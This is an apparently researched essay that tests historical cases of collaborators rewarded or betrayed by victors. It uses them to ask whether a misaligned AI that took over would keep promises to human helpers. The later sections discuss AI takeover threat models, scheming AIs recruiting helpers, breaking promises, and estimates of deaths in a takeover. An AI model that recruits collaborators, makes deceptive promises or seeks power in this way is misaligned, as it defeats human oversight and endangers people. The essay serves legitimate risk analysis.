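Some of the disputed outcomes depend on when they are judged. Wu Sangui counts as lastingly rewarded after 25 years, but after 37 his family had lost everything. Ciudad Vieja fits none of the usual labels, because Spain rejected the veterans' main claim but granted part of it to their descendants. The Left SRs are a weaker example of betrayal than Makhno because they had killed the German ambassador.

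Leaders usually did better than their followers, as in Tlaxcala, India and Laos. The exception was China, where most of the soldiers and officials who went over to the Qing kept their careers, while Wu lost his province and his dynasty.

The best predictor of whether helpers were rewarded is whether the victor still needed something only they could provide, though no single condition separates the groups that were rewarded from those that weren't. Having an army sometimes won a helper its reward and sometimes provoked an attack, and written promises mostly helped the helpers' descendants. But eleven cases are far too few to separate the effects of seven possible causes.

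### Was the helper still needed?

A fair test of whether an ally was still useful is whether the enemy or task for which the victor had recruited them still existed. Assuming that any ally the victor discarded must have become useless would make the argument circular.

By that test, usefulness explains most of the cases in the table. The last Ming claimant was dead when Kangxi ordered Wu out of Yunnan, and Wrangel had left Crimea when the Bolsheviks attacked Makhno. Iraq had conceded the border the shah wanted when he abandoned the Iraqi Kurds, and Islamic State had lost its territory before American troops stepped aside in Syria. Britain, by contrast, needed the Indian princes to govern two-fifths of the country for as long as it stayed, and Rome wanted Italian soldiers for its next war.

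The test is worse at predicting how quickly rewards stop. Barzani lost his support overnight and Makhno lost his after eleven days, but Wu kept Yunnan for more than a decade after he finished the work. India kept paying its princes for over twenty years after they handed over their states.

A useful helper could also be easy to replace, as Mir Jafar was in Bengal. The East India Company annexed Oudh even though its rulers were still obedient.

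Some late rewards went to people who had long stopped being useful. Ciudad Vieja won its tax relief almost a century after the invasion, and Congress eased the citizenship test for Hmong veterans 25 years after their army collapsed. Persistent petitioning and influential friends explain these rewards better than military need does.

### Could the helper strike back?

The Italians benefited from being feared as former allies, and the same kind of fear probably made Haldimand more generous to the Six Nations. The Harkis had given back their weapons and the friendly Creeks were starving, so neither could punish a broken promise. But Wu and Makhno both had armies, and their partners moved against them largely for that reason.

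The timing of the attack may explain part of this difference. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that rulers turn on powerful supporters when those supporters are temporarily weak, whereas earlier researchers had mostly expected purges when the danger of a coup was high. A purge when that danger is high can set off the coup it is meant to prevent. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, and the army overthrew him within 17 hours.

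In Sudduth's model, a dictator can begin weakening his officers now, but the purge takes time to work, so they can still strike first. Let p₁ be the chance that a coup would succeed today, and p₂ the chance that it would succeed later if he left them alone. A purge of severity c cuts the later chance to p₂/(1 + c). The officers will tolerate the purge if waiting leaves them no worse off than a coup today, so the harshest purge he can safely carry out is

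c = p₂/p₁ − 1.

Suppose a coup would have a 20% chance of succeeding today and a 50% chance in two years. The dictator can hold the later chance down to 20% with a purge that sets c at 1.5. If the state's income is worth 100 and a successful coup would leave the officers with 80, they will accept a share of 40 when their chance is 50%, but only 16 when it is 20%. The purge therefore saves him 24 in pay, and he gains from it as long as carrying it out costs less than that. If the officers already have a 50% chance today, he cannot purge them without provoking a coup.

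To test this, Sudduth recorded purges of military and security chiefs under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. Dictators purged these chiefs in 320 of the 3,200 years of rule in the data, and were more likely to when the risk of a coup was low. Dictators who had taken power in a coup were most likely to purge at the beginning of their rule, because their success had just shown how much support they had. Gaafar Nimeiry seized power in Sudan in 1969 and within a few months dismissed three of the officers who had put him there.

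Helpers may therefore be in most danger just after the victory for which they expect a reward. The Bolsheviks' attack on Makhno fits this pattern well, because part of his army was still in Crimea among a much larger Red force. Kangxi's order to Wu does not fit, because Wu's army was at full strength, and the order led to an eight-year war.

### Was the helper a rival?

The Left SRs, Makhno and Wu could each have taken followers or territory that the victor wanted. Fu Zuoyi had no such following once he had surrendered his army, and he became a minister. Rivalry therefore helps explain why victors destroyed some of their helpers, but not why others were neglected, since neither the Harkis nor the Hmong threatened anyone's power in Paris or Washington. The Italians are also an exception, because Rome took them in even though they had set up a rival state.

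The economist Gordon Tullock expected the members of a junta to keep expelling one another until one man ruled. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin discuss this prediction, and their 2008 model of coalitions shows why the expulsions can stop earlier. In the model's simplest form, each member has a fixed amount of power, and any group with more than half of the total can expel the rest for good. No one can make a binding promise not to expel a partner later. Members want above all to stay in, and those who stay gain from sharing with fewer people.

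Take three members with power 3, 4 and 5. The total is 12, so any two of them can expel the third. But no pair is safe for its weaker member:

- If 3 and 4 expel 5, then 4 has more than half of the remaining 7 and expels 3.
- If 3 and 5 expel 4, then 5 expels 3.
- If 4 and 5 expel 3, then 5 expels 4.

The weaker member of each pair can foresee this and refuses to join, so all three stay even though they don't trust one another.

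If a fourth member with power 10 joins, the total is 22, and the original three have 12 between them, just enough to expel him. They can do it safely because they already know that their group of three will hold together. None of them will side with him instead, because he is so strong that he would have more than half the power in any smaller group and could then expel his partners. With power 13, he would outweigh the other three combined and could expel them.

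By the same arithmetic, a victory can break up a stable partnership. If the member with power 5 gains most from the war and rises to 8, while his partners stay at 3 and 4, he holds 8 of the 15 and no longer needs either of them. Making expulsion harder doesn't always protect the weakest member. If it takes more than two-thirds of the power, then at the original powers of 5, 4 and 3, the two strongest can safely join forces to expel the weakest, because the member with 5 could not then expel the member with 4.

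The Left SRs' history partly fits this model. They helped the Bolsheviks close the Constituent Assembly, where the main SR party was much stronger than either of them, and this left them alone with a stronger partner. In the model, they would have foreseen this. But in 1918 they may have misjudged the Bolsheviks, or thought that the land reform and their government posts were worth the risk.

*To Purge or Not to Purge?* (Goldring and Matthews, 2021) provides some evidence that founding partners are in more danger than later recruits. The study followed 572 members of 16 ruling bodies, such as the Soviet Politburo and Chile's junta, between 1922 and 2020. Dictators purged 31.7% of the members who had served since the regime began, compared with 10.5% of those who joined later. Founders often have their own followers and have bargained for their posts, while later recruits usually owe their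 posts to the dictator.

A purge here means losing every official post, and half of the purged founders were also imprisoned or put under house arrest. The two-thirds of founders who were not purged were not all safe, since some died in office or saw their regime fall. The sample is not random, and more than a quarter of it sat on the Soviet Politburo.

Rulers may also avoid promoting able people in the first place. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) reviews research on why dictators give jobs that require competence to political loyalists. The talent and independence that made a helper valuable in the war may make the victor especially reluctant to have him in government.

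Phillips and Wolford's *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* counts 26 winning coalitions of states since 1815, and in 12 of them at least two members later fought each other. Its model suggests that promises within a winning coalition are easier to believe when the defeated side is still strong enough to threaten all its members. This fits the cases in which a helper lost its value as soon as the shared enemy was gone.

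### What did the reward cost?

Victors found it easier to give rewards that cost them little. Coats of arms for Tlaxcala cost Spain less than freedom from tribute, and the law for Hmong veterans cost Congress almost nothing. Allies had a much harder time getting or keeping land that the victor also wanted. The friendly Creeks lost half of their land, and the Nizam of Hyderabad never recovered Berar.

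But there are large exceptions on both sides. Rome gave the Italians citizenship even though this more than doubled the number of citizens and diluted the votes of the old ones. India abolished privy purses that cost it very little. In the summer of 1962 France was taking in hundreds of thousands of European settlers from Algeria, so the expense of moving a much smaller number of Harki families cannot be the main reason it suspended their convoys.

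### Did a written promise help?

The Italians got citizenship without a written promise. Makhno's signed agreement lasted less than two months. Philip II's decree of 1585 exempted the Tlaxcalans from tribute, but they kept paying it.

A court could delay the loss of a reward if the government was willing to obey the ruling. The Indian princes' victory in the Supreme Court preserved their privy purses for another year. More often, documents helped people who went to court long afterwards. The Six Nations are still suing over a grant made in 1784, and descendants of Indian rulers have used the covenants to defend palaces and other private property.

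Research on American treaties gives some reason to think that power matters more than procedure. Spirling (2012), in *U.S. treaty making with American Indians*, digitised nearly 600 agreements signed between 1784 and 1911. He used a computer analysis of their wording to place them on a scale from mild to harsh, according to how much land and other resources each nation had to give up. Historians had often regarded 1871, when Congress took away the president's power to make treaties with Native nations, as a turning point.

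The terms changed little after 1871. They had become harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the nations it dealt with grew weaker. Spirling (2014) concludes that institutional arrangements make little difference to the weaker side when the stronger one has overwhelming economic and military power.

That conclusion may be too broad. The 1871 reform changed who negotiated for the United States, so it is a poor test of what an independent court could have done for the other side. The scale measures what the treaties required. It doesn't show whether the government complied, or whether nations that had fought for the United States got milder terms than its enemies. The friendly Creeks got very harsh terms in 1814, several years before the general change.

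### Did it matter whether the patron stayed?

Every abandoned group in the table had a patron that left or made peace with someone else. This is partly true by definition. A victor that stays can keep rewarding its helpers, as Britain did in India. It can also come to want what they have, as the Qing wanted Yunnan and the United States wanted Creek land.

What happens to a departing patron's helpers depends heavily on who governs next, as the contrast between Malaya and Algeria shows. A recruit in Algeria in 1957 needed to consider whether the FLN could win, as well as whether France was sincere.

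Public attention in the patron's country helped save lives in Iraq in 1991 and Afghanistan in 2021, but it did not preserve the Syrian Kurds' self-government in 2026.

A public that cares may also want the promise broken. Roman voters did not want to share their citizenship in 122 BC, and Indian voters gave Indira Gandhi the majority she needed to abolish the privy purses. A helper therefore does better with a small group of committed friends, such as former comrades or voters in Minnesota, than with a public that would have to give something up to keep the promise.

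### How often do states honour their alliances?

Formal alliances between states provide many more cases than local collaborators do. Two studies from around 1980 found that states joined their allies' wars only 27% and 23% of the time. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) argues that these figures are too pessimistic, because many treaties apply only in particular circumstances and some require only neutrality. It compared what each state did with what its treaty required, and found that states honoured 74.5% of the commitments tested by war between 1816 and 1944.

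Later research found that states honoured their alliance commitments less often. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), whose work Storm (2023) reviews in *Measuring alliance reliability*, extended the count to 2003 and found a rate of 50% overall and 41% for defence pacts. The decline came after 1945. Storm's figures imply that states honoured about 36 of 59 defence commitments before then and only 6 of 43 afterwards.

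Storm gives several reasons to doubt that allies became so unreliable. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann counted a defence pact as honoured only if the ally entered the war, which meant contributing at least 1,000 troops or losing 100 in battle. Sending weapons or warships did not count. They also looked only at wars between states, which tested 19% of the defence alliances in force after 1945, compared with 53% in the earlier period. The data therefore exclude any alliance that deterred every attacker.

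This method can give odd results. By its count, the United States honoured none of its commitments after 1945, but there were only five tests, and two came from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras. The United States had promised to defend both countries, so it could not have fought for one without fighting against the other.

The newest estimate falls between the earlier ones. Using updated data and several coding rules, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) conclude in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* that states honoured about two-thirds of the alliances tested by war over two centuries. They also find that reliability was lower after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but a few closely related cases account for much of that decline.

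Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that states were more likely to violate their alliance commitments if their power or their way of making policy had changed since they signed. Major powers and non-democracies were also more likely to do so. The findings about power are what we would expect from the commitment problem, since a state that has grown stronger needs its ally less, and a major power has less to fear from a disappointed ally.

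Other researchers dispute the result for democracies. Gartzke and Gleditsch, in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, suggest that democracies gain most from formal commitments because their informal promises are less believable. On this view, a democracy's lasting alliances are poor evidence that it will fight. Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies tend to be in peaceful regions, where few wars test their promises. Either argument should make a local militia cautious about relying on a patron just because it holds elections.

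These figures are also a poor guide for most collaborators, because they cover only written agreements between independent states, which excludes the Harkis, the Hmong and Syria's Kurds. Sudduth's data cover officers and security chiefs, and Goldring and Matthews studied people who had already reached the top of a government. A village militia usually has less power than any of these states or officials, and often has only an officer's word to rely on. Two-thirds is probably too hopeful a base rate for such a group. The nearest comparable count is Scheipers's, in which loyalist auxiliaries fared well in three of six wars.

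## Why did conquerors keep collaborators alive, and would a misaligned AI?

A collaborator can lose the promised reward and still live, as Tlaxcala's commoners and most of the friendly Creeks did. Of the eleven groups of helpers, from Rome's allies to the Kurds, the victors themselves destroyed only two, Wu Sangui's following and the Bolsheviks' revolutionary partners.

Conquerors usually had practical reasons to keep people alive, whether or not they paid them. An AI that had taken power might share some of these reasons for a few years and never share others.

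### What conquerors needed from the people they ruled

Ronald Robinson argued in a 1972 essay, "Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism", that empires depended on local help. He asked how a handful of European officials had managed to control the large and varied societies of Africa and Asia. According to *Informal Empire*, a history of that term, collaboration made empire work both where Europeans governed directly and where they only exerted influence. The Historical Association's *The New Imperialism* summarises Robinson as arguing that Europeans would have found conquest difficult, if not impossible, without African collaborators.

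Colonial staffing figures support him. Richens (2009), in *The Economic Legacies of the ‘Thin White Line’*, found that barely 3,000 European administrators governed nearly 90 million Africans in the British, French and Belgian colonies of the late 1930s, or about one for every 30,000 people. Lugard (1926), in *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa*, called co-operation "the key-note of success" in colonial administration. Lugard had governed Nigeria and had an interest in describing his rule as co-operative, but he could hardly have governed without local rulers.

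Labour and tribute made conquered land worth having. Local soldiers cost less than European ones, and local officials knew who owned what. Chiefs also gave foreign rule some legitimacy. A historian quoted by Richens called this "the best available makeshift" for a colonial state short of money. Where a community had no chief, officials appointed one, but he could do little unless people accepted him. Officials often couldn't check what they were told about local custom. One in Ghana complained that few people knew much ancient tradition, but that making up new traditions had become "a rural industry".

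Conquerors also had to think about the next recruit, as the Chinese Communists did when they made Fu Zuoyi a minister.

Robinson's critics accept that empires needed local help but doubt that this explains much. Bührer and colleagues concede that the theory may be something of a truism, although most earlier historians had ignored the point. They also think Robinson divided people too neatly into colonisers and colonised and concentrated too much on elites. Colin Newbury, in *Patrons, Clients, and Empire*, rejects "collaboration" as an explanation and looks instead to patron-client ties that existed before the Europeans came. Local rulers could gain money and security for their dynasties by accepting European supremacy, and risked losing their thrones if they refused.

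That threat matters for a collaborator's survival because a conqueror who needs chiefs can still replace any one of them, as the East India Company replaced Mir Jafar.

Most of these reasons also applied to people who had never helped the conqueror. Spain wanted tribute from the Maya as well as from the veterans who had defeated them, and a ruler looking for legitimacy may prefer a respected former enemy to an unpopular ally. Only the wish to attract more recruits gave a conqueror a reason to spare helpers in particular, and by Myerson's reasoning even that did not protect all of them.

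### Which of these reasons would an AI share?

An AI would have plenty of administrators, because it could run as many copies of itself as its computers allowed, probably enough to assign several to every village. Discarding intermediaries could also weaken an empire. Bührer and colleagues write that colonial governments lost touch with their subjects when they replaced chiefs with bureaucracies, and count this among the main causes of decolonisation. An AI that could speak every local language and watch events directly would be much less likely to lose touch.

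People's practical know-how might give an AI a longer-lasting reason to keep them alive. In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of what the workers know has never been written down. Ajeya Cotra, who works for the AI evaluator METR, replies that companies will already have trained AIs on these tasks because it is profitable, or that the AIs will learn by trial and error. A technician who teaches an AI to run such a machine becomes less necessary to it, much like a guide who has shown an army the way through the mountains.

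Human soldiers would probably lose their value too. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an automated economy could make weapons without human workers and would need fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. In Binder's view, governments have had to listen to their citizens partly because they needed people to pay taxes and fight. Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people, and full automation "could make every state a petrostate". Binder is writing about human governments, but the argument applies at least as strongly to an AI.

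Legitimacy would be useful to an AI for as long as people could sabotage power lines or shut down data centres. A trusted politician could prevent much of this by telling people not to do it. The AI's reputation among possible recruits would matter only while it still had people to recruit, for instance in a country it did not yet control.

Competition between several AIs could make both of these reasons last longer, as rivalry between Roman factions helped the Italians. But rivals can also cooperate against a third party. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) expects competing AIs to join forces against humans, and points out that colonial powers constantly fought one another while taking over other people's countries.

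### How long would an AI need human workers?

The strongest reason for an AI to keep people alive after a takeover is that it would need their physical labour. In January 2026 Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, proposed watching for a "self-sufficient" AI population, one that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Its robots would have to maintain power plants and buildings, mine quartz, and make the chips the AIs run on. An AI that killed everyone before robots could do all this would eventually destroy itself too. But Cotra thinks AIs could take over the world and hold it securely while still relying on people for important physical tasks.

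The length of this transitional period is very uncertain. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years and a 10 or 20% chance of never happening. Lee points to how slowly machines spread in the physical world. Six years earlier, small delivery robots on a university campus had seemed about to appear everywhere, but they still haven't. Robots also lack good hands and break down too often. Once a humanoid robot can do everything a person can, Lee expects it to take another ten to twenty years to build 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

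Cotra thinks the robots' bodies are less of a problem than their brains, which better AI could improve quickly. Very capable AIs might also do without humanoid robots, perhaps by designing tiny machines that reproduce themselves.

Binder assumes that AI can already do the mental work that people do, and asks how fast industry could then grow without any new technology. Binder uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. Growth would be slower at first, because few of the necessary machines exist. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

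Cotra guesses that the current AI population depends on tens of millions of people. If one robot could replace one worker, Binder's forecast implies that the transition would end within a few years of the arrival of AI that can do human mental work. The real process would probably be messier. Lee points out that a mine in Chile needs somebody on site, so surplus robots elsewhere may not help.

Human workers could even become more valuable for a while. Binder expects that factories might employ more people during the first rush to build robots. Suppose people still had to do one in 20 tasks. Workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. With output doubling every year, that would take a little over four years, and Binder expects AIs to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

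These workers might not need much skill. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that superintelligent AIs could coach unskilled people through construction work over their phones. Lee can similarly imagine people wearing cameras and earpieces and doing what the AI tells them, a decade or more before robots could replace them, but hopes that nobody would put up with it.

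An AI that needed such workers would need a great many, but it wouldn't need any specific person. Tens of millions of workers would be less than 1% of the world's population. Even counting the farmers, doctors and others who would keep them alive and healthy, an AI interested only in labour might have no use for most people.

The transitional period could also end before a takeover begins. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own operations as fast as they can, for ordinary commercial reasons. An AI that waited until robots ran the mines and power stations would not need human workers when it seized power.

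An AI that tried to take over earlier would depend on people for longer, but it might also be more dangerous to them. Ryan Greenblatt argues in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) that less powerful AIs would find it harder to be sure of winning without killing large numbers of people. Such an AI could therefore need some people as workers and see many others as a threat.

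### Would it spare people it no longer needed?

Soares argues that an AI indifferent to humans would spare no one. It could burn living things for energy, and the Earth would freeze anyway if the AI enclosed the sun to collect its power. It would also have reason to worry that humans might build another superintelligence. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after cars were invented. Many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like them. Soares expects that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit would be almost as hard as aligning it fully.

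Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that killing humanity would gain an AI very little, perhaps between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. A very slight preference for or against human survival could therefore decide whether it killed people, and Christiano saw no good reason to be confident that an AI would lack one. He put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths nearer to 50% than 99%. Another commenter added that an advanced AI society could easily assign several superintelligent guards to every human, so the danger of a rival AI would not force it to kill everyone. Christiano was more worried about war between AIs, where, to gain a few days on an opponent, an AI might destroy the conditions people need to live.

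Greenblatt, who used this reasoning to make rough estimates, agrees that an AI with no motive to keep people alive would kill them, probably as a side effect of industrial growth. But by these estimates, protecting people would probably delay that growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Because the AI could later use resources far beyond Earth, the delay would reduce what it eventually has by well under a billionth.

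Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. It might care slightly about humans, or expect aliens or other powerful beings to reward it for sparing them. He puts the chance that a small motive would not be enough at about 20%, because the AI might be impatient, be racing other AIs, or never get round to acting on the motive. That leaves roughly a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the AI has a small motive and that it is enough to prevent mass death from industrial growth.

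People could still die in the takeover itself, or because the AI actively wanted to kill them. Taking everything together, Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance of human extinction if misaligned AIs take over. If humanity survives, about 35% of people die on average. The expected share of people who die is therefore

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51,

or about half. Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative, so the second decimal place means nothing.

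Survival could also be grim. An AI with only slight concern for people might boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter.

These estimates leave out a case that matters a great deal to a possible collaborator, in which an AI buys its way to power and pays its helpers. Greenblatt's definition of takeover excludes power that an AI acquires through payment or trade with humans if it largely keeps its side of the deals, so the 50% figure doesn't estimate what would happen to people in that case.

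Some readers thought Greenblatt too hopeful. One put the chance that the AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%, and argued that if developers had managed to make an AI value real human beings, it probably wouldn't have taken over.

John Clark Levin objected in 2026 that Greenblatt gives too much weight to outcomes in which a large part of humanity dies and the rest survives. Levin expects either few deaths or near-extinction. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, and would either stop the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. Armies, hospitals and power grids can keep deaths low until they fail, after which deaths may rise very quickly. Levin loosely compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

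Levin gives a 29% chance that everyone dies or that only a tiny remnant survives in zoo-like conditions, a 63% chance that AI kills fewer than 1% of people, and an 8% chance of something in between. These figures cover all futures, including those with no takeover. If a takeover occurs, Levin puts expected deaths at about 89% of people. These estimates are consistent only if nearly all of the 63% consists of futures without a takeover.

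Greenblatt's 50% is an average that already includes a substantial chance of extinction, so the two forecasts are more alike than they seem. They differ mainly over whether an AI that had won would tolerate survivors. Levin's point about resistance is persuasive if people can still fight when the worst damage begins, but weaker if the AI has already disarmed them, because controlling them might then take almost no effort.

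### Would helpers be safer than other people?

Once an AI was fully in control, people who had helped it would probably be little more likely to survive than those who hadn't. If it cared slightly about humans, or expected a reward for preserving them, it would also have a reason to spare people who had resisted it. Sparing everyone would take so few of its resources that it would hardly need to choose. If it was indifferent, past service would give it no reason to spare anyone unless it valued keeping its word for its own sake. In Levin's scenario of a tiny remnant, an AI would have to choose, but it might select people for their health or genetic variety and ignore what they had done for it.

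An AI would have more reason to keep its helpers alive during the takeover and the years just after it. Greenblatt suggests that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies for a transitional period. The AI could also warn its helpers before an attack or move them somewhere safe, and it would have good reason to while it still needed their work.

Cotra wants researchers to track how many people AIs depend on, because once that number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group could make a takeover possible. But Cotra mentions "coerced people" alongside "willing defectors", and if threats worked as well as promises, a willing helper would be no safer than a prisoner with the same skills.

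Some helpers might be in more danger than their neighbours. The engineers who kept an AI's data centres running would be very useful to it at first, but they would also know its weaknesses and be among the people best able to build the rival that Soares thinks an AI would fear.

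## How much does this history tell us about a promise made by an AI?

Writers on AI have used the history of conquest mainly to argue about whether an AI could take over the world, and have said less about what would happen to its helpers. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) pointed out that small Spanish and Portuguese forces, whose technology was better but not enormously better, beat far larger powers. He attributed much of their success to diplomacy, which included winning local allies and knowing when they could get away with breaking their word. He thought an AI might similarly win through a human faction that took its advice, and end up ruling that faction too.

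He also wrote that the Spaniards later betrayed their native allies "in violation of the treaties they had signed". The Spaniards' treatment of Tlaxcala was more mixed, and no treaty between Tlaxcala and Cortés survives.

Kokotajlo, who said he was not a historian, expected readers to accuse him of picking convenient cases. He replied that Cortés and Pizarro had led him to predict a third, similar conqueror, and that he had then found Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. This is a reasonable defense of his choice of conquests, but he made no similar check on how conquerors treated their allies.

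### Two reasons to expect a broken promise

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine humans letting a young AI become superintelligent in return for a promised share of the universe. Their reasoning also applies to a person who helps an AI now and hopes for a reward later.

Yudkowsky and Soares's first reason is that an AI probably wouldn't value keeping promises for its own sake. People benefit from a good reputation, but evolution could not easily produce people who kept only the promises that affected their reputation. People evolved a general distaste for cheating instead, so they sometimes keep their word when they have nothing to gain. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training an AI would happen to produce the same distaste.

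The second reason is that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to the Europeans who drove Native American nations off land guaranteed by treaty once those nations could no longer resist. They also mention Mir Jafar. However, they acknowledge that some Europeans mostly kept their agreements and that many rulers generously rewarded foreign supporters.

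Yudkowsky and Soares attribute such exceptions largely to human honour, which an AI might lack. But the best-rewarded collaborators usually had something the victor still needed, as the Indian princes did. If need explains more of the rewards than honour does, a lack of honour would matter less than they suggest, and their second reason would matter more, because an AI that had won might need nothing from its helpers.

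An AI could also make a promise sincerely and still fail to keep it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a weaker AI cannot bind the smarter one it becomes, and remark that most adults don't feel obliged to keep promises they made at the age of four. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* adds that an early misaligned AI should expect more capable models, which may well have different goals, to replace it. The AI that recruits a helper may therefore not be the one that wins. Stuart Methven was in a similar position in 1961, when he assured Vang Pao of American support he had no authority to offer.

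Current language models already make promises they can't keep because developers have deployed them without the means to do so. *Empty Commitments* (2026) distinguishes this problem from breaking a promise the model could have kept.

To show why it matters that a helper can't check an AI's promise, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a used car worth $10,000 to a buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer should pay $8,000 for it only if the chance that it works is above 80%. But if the salesmen can tell which customers know nothing about cars, they will bring those customers the broken ones. An ignorant customer can then learn very little from the share of good cars they sold in the past. Similarly, an AI might keep its promises to partners who could inspect its reasoning and cheat those who couldn't.

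Yudkowsky and Soares think two superintelligences could make binding deals by inspecting each other's minds. Their research institute, MIRI, designed a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots can prove this about each other even if their code differs. A human helper has no comparable way to check what a future superintelligence would do.

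### Reasons to hope for some return

A more hopeful argument is that a powerful AI is not especially likely to choose destruction, because greater ability makes it easier not only to destroy a rival but also to avoid or trade with one. Creatures with conflicting aims often leave one another alone or even cooperate. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away and find rodents more easily near the monkeys. People could kill far more jellyfish than they do, but usually avoid them.

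This is some reason to think an AI might tolerate people, but only a weak reason to expect it to keep a promise to reward a collaborator. The wolves and the monkeys help each other every day, whereas a collaborator finishes the work before the reward is due.

In an online discussion, one commenter imagined living under alien oppressors who were building AIs. The commenter said they would probably side with the AIs and expect a decent chance of something in return, because AIs might be better than the aliens at coordinating and rewarding those who had helped them.

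Helping AIs in return for a promised reward could be a sensible gamble for someone desperate enough. Suppose life under the oppressors is worth 10, the promised reward 100, and betrayal 0. Helping is then worthwhile if there is more than a 10% chance that the AIs will keep their promise. But someone whose present life is worth 60 would need a chance above 60%. The Cañari, whom Atahualpa had massacred, were much closer to the first case than most people alive today are.

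Other participants raised two objections. A ruthless AI could keep all its small promises as long as people could still stop it, so a good record would not show what it would do after winning. And if AIs could make believable promises to a few collaborators, they could presumably offer everyone a peaceful settlement too.

### How good is the historical sample?

The eleven groups, from Rome's allies to the Kurds, probably over-represent famous betrayals. Betrayed allies make better subjects for books, and their descendants may still be campaigning or in court, as those of the Harkis and the Six Nations are. Few people think of Rome's Italian citizens as former collaborators, and the thousands of Ming officials and soldiers who kept their careers under the Qing are much less famous than Wu Sangui.

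Some losses are also missing from the record. Tlaxcala could complain for centuries because it still had a council to write letters, but a village militia whose members all died left no one to complain. So we can't correct for the famous betrayals simply by raising the success rate.

The cases are also linked, because the United States was a patron of the Hmong, the Afghans and the Kurds, and Spain ruled both Tlaxcala and Ciudad Vieja. Another problem is that counting by group can give one dissatisfied prince the same weight as an entire people.

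### Turning eleven cases into an estimate

A simple formula, known as Laplace's rule of succession, gives a rough estimate from a small sample. We begin by treating every possible rate of payment, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. If victors paid in k out of n past cases, the chance that the next one pays is

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

By a strict standard, only the Italians and the Indian princes received a lasting reward. With k = 2 and n = 11, the estimate is 3/13, or 23%. A looser standard might also count the Tlaxcalans, Ciudad Vieja, the Hmong and the Kurds, who each eventually gained something substantial. That makes six groups and raises the estimate to 7/13, or 54%. Adding the Six Nations' reserve and the Afghans who reached the United States would raise it to 9/13, or 69%.

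Even the strict figure is very imprecise. Under the formula's assumptions, there is a 90% chance that the true rate lies between about 7% and 44%. If we count the three American cases as one and the two Spanish cases as one, eight cases remain and the strict estimate becomes 3/10, or 30%.

The AI might also be so unlike any human victor that these cases tell us nothing about it. If d is the chance of this, h is the historical estimate, and a is the chance that such an unfamiliar AI would pay, the overall chance of payment is

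(1 − d)h + da.

The values of d and a below are only illustrations.

| Chance that the AI is unlike any human victor (d) | Chance that such an AI pays (a) | Result with the strict estimate | Result with the looser estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 14% | 29% |
| 80% | 5% | 9% | 15% |
| 50% | 90% | 57% | 72% |
| 80% | 90% | 77% | 83% |

When d is 80%, moving from the strict estimate to the looser one changes the answer by only 6 percentage points, while raising a from 5% to 90% changes it by 68 points. For someone who thinks an AI would be very different from Spain or Britain, what the AI would want therefore matters more than how to classify Tlaxcala. All these figures assume that the AI that made the promise is the one that wins.

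### How would an AI differ from a human victor?

An AI in full control would have no future recruits to impress, and the gap in power between it and its human allies could be far wider than in any of the historical cases. The Italians could fight Rome, and even the veterans of Ciudad Vieja could hire lawyers, but people might have no way to resist or sue a superintelligence.

On the other hand, an AI that controlled the world's industry could keep a few thousand helpers in luxury for a tiny share of its output. The low cost would remove one reason to break the promise, but the AI would still need a reason to keep it. India ended the privy purses it had promised its former princes, even though the payments were a small expense. The low cost would matter more if the AI had some slight preference for keeping its word.

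It would also help if the AI's aims were modest. Redwood Research suggests that some misaligned AIs might want things that people could provide fairly easily, or might care little about controlling all future resources. Such an AI would have plenty to spare for its helpers after a victory. But it might prefer a safe bargain with its developers to a risky takeover, and then it would not need collaborators.

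Rival AIs could make a promise more credible if they refused to deal with an AI that had cheated its human helpers. But like the courtiers Myerson describes, they might ignore the mistreatment of outsiders.

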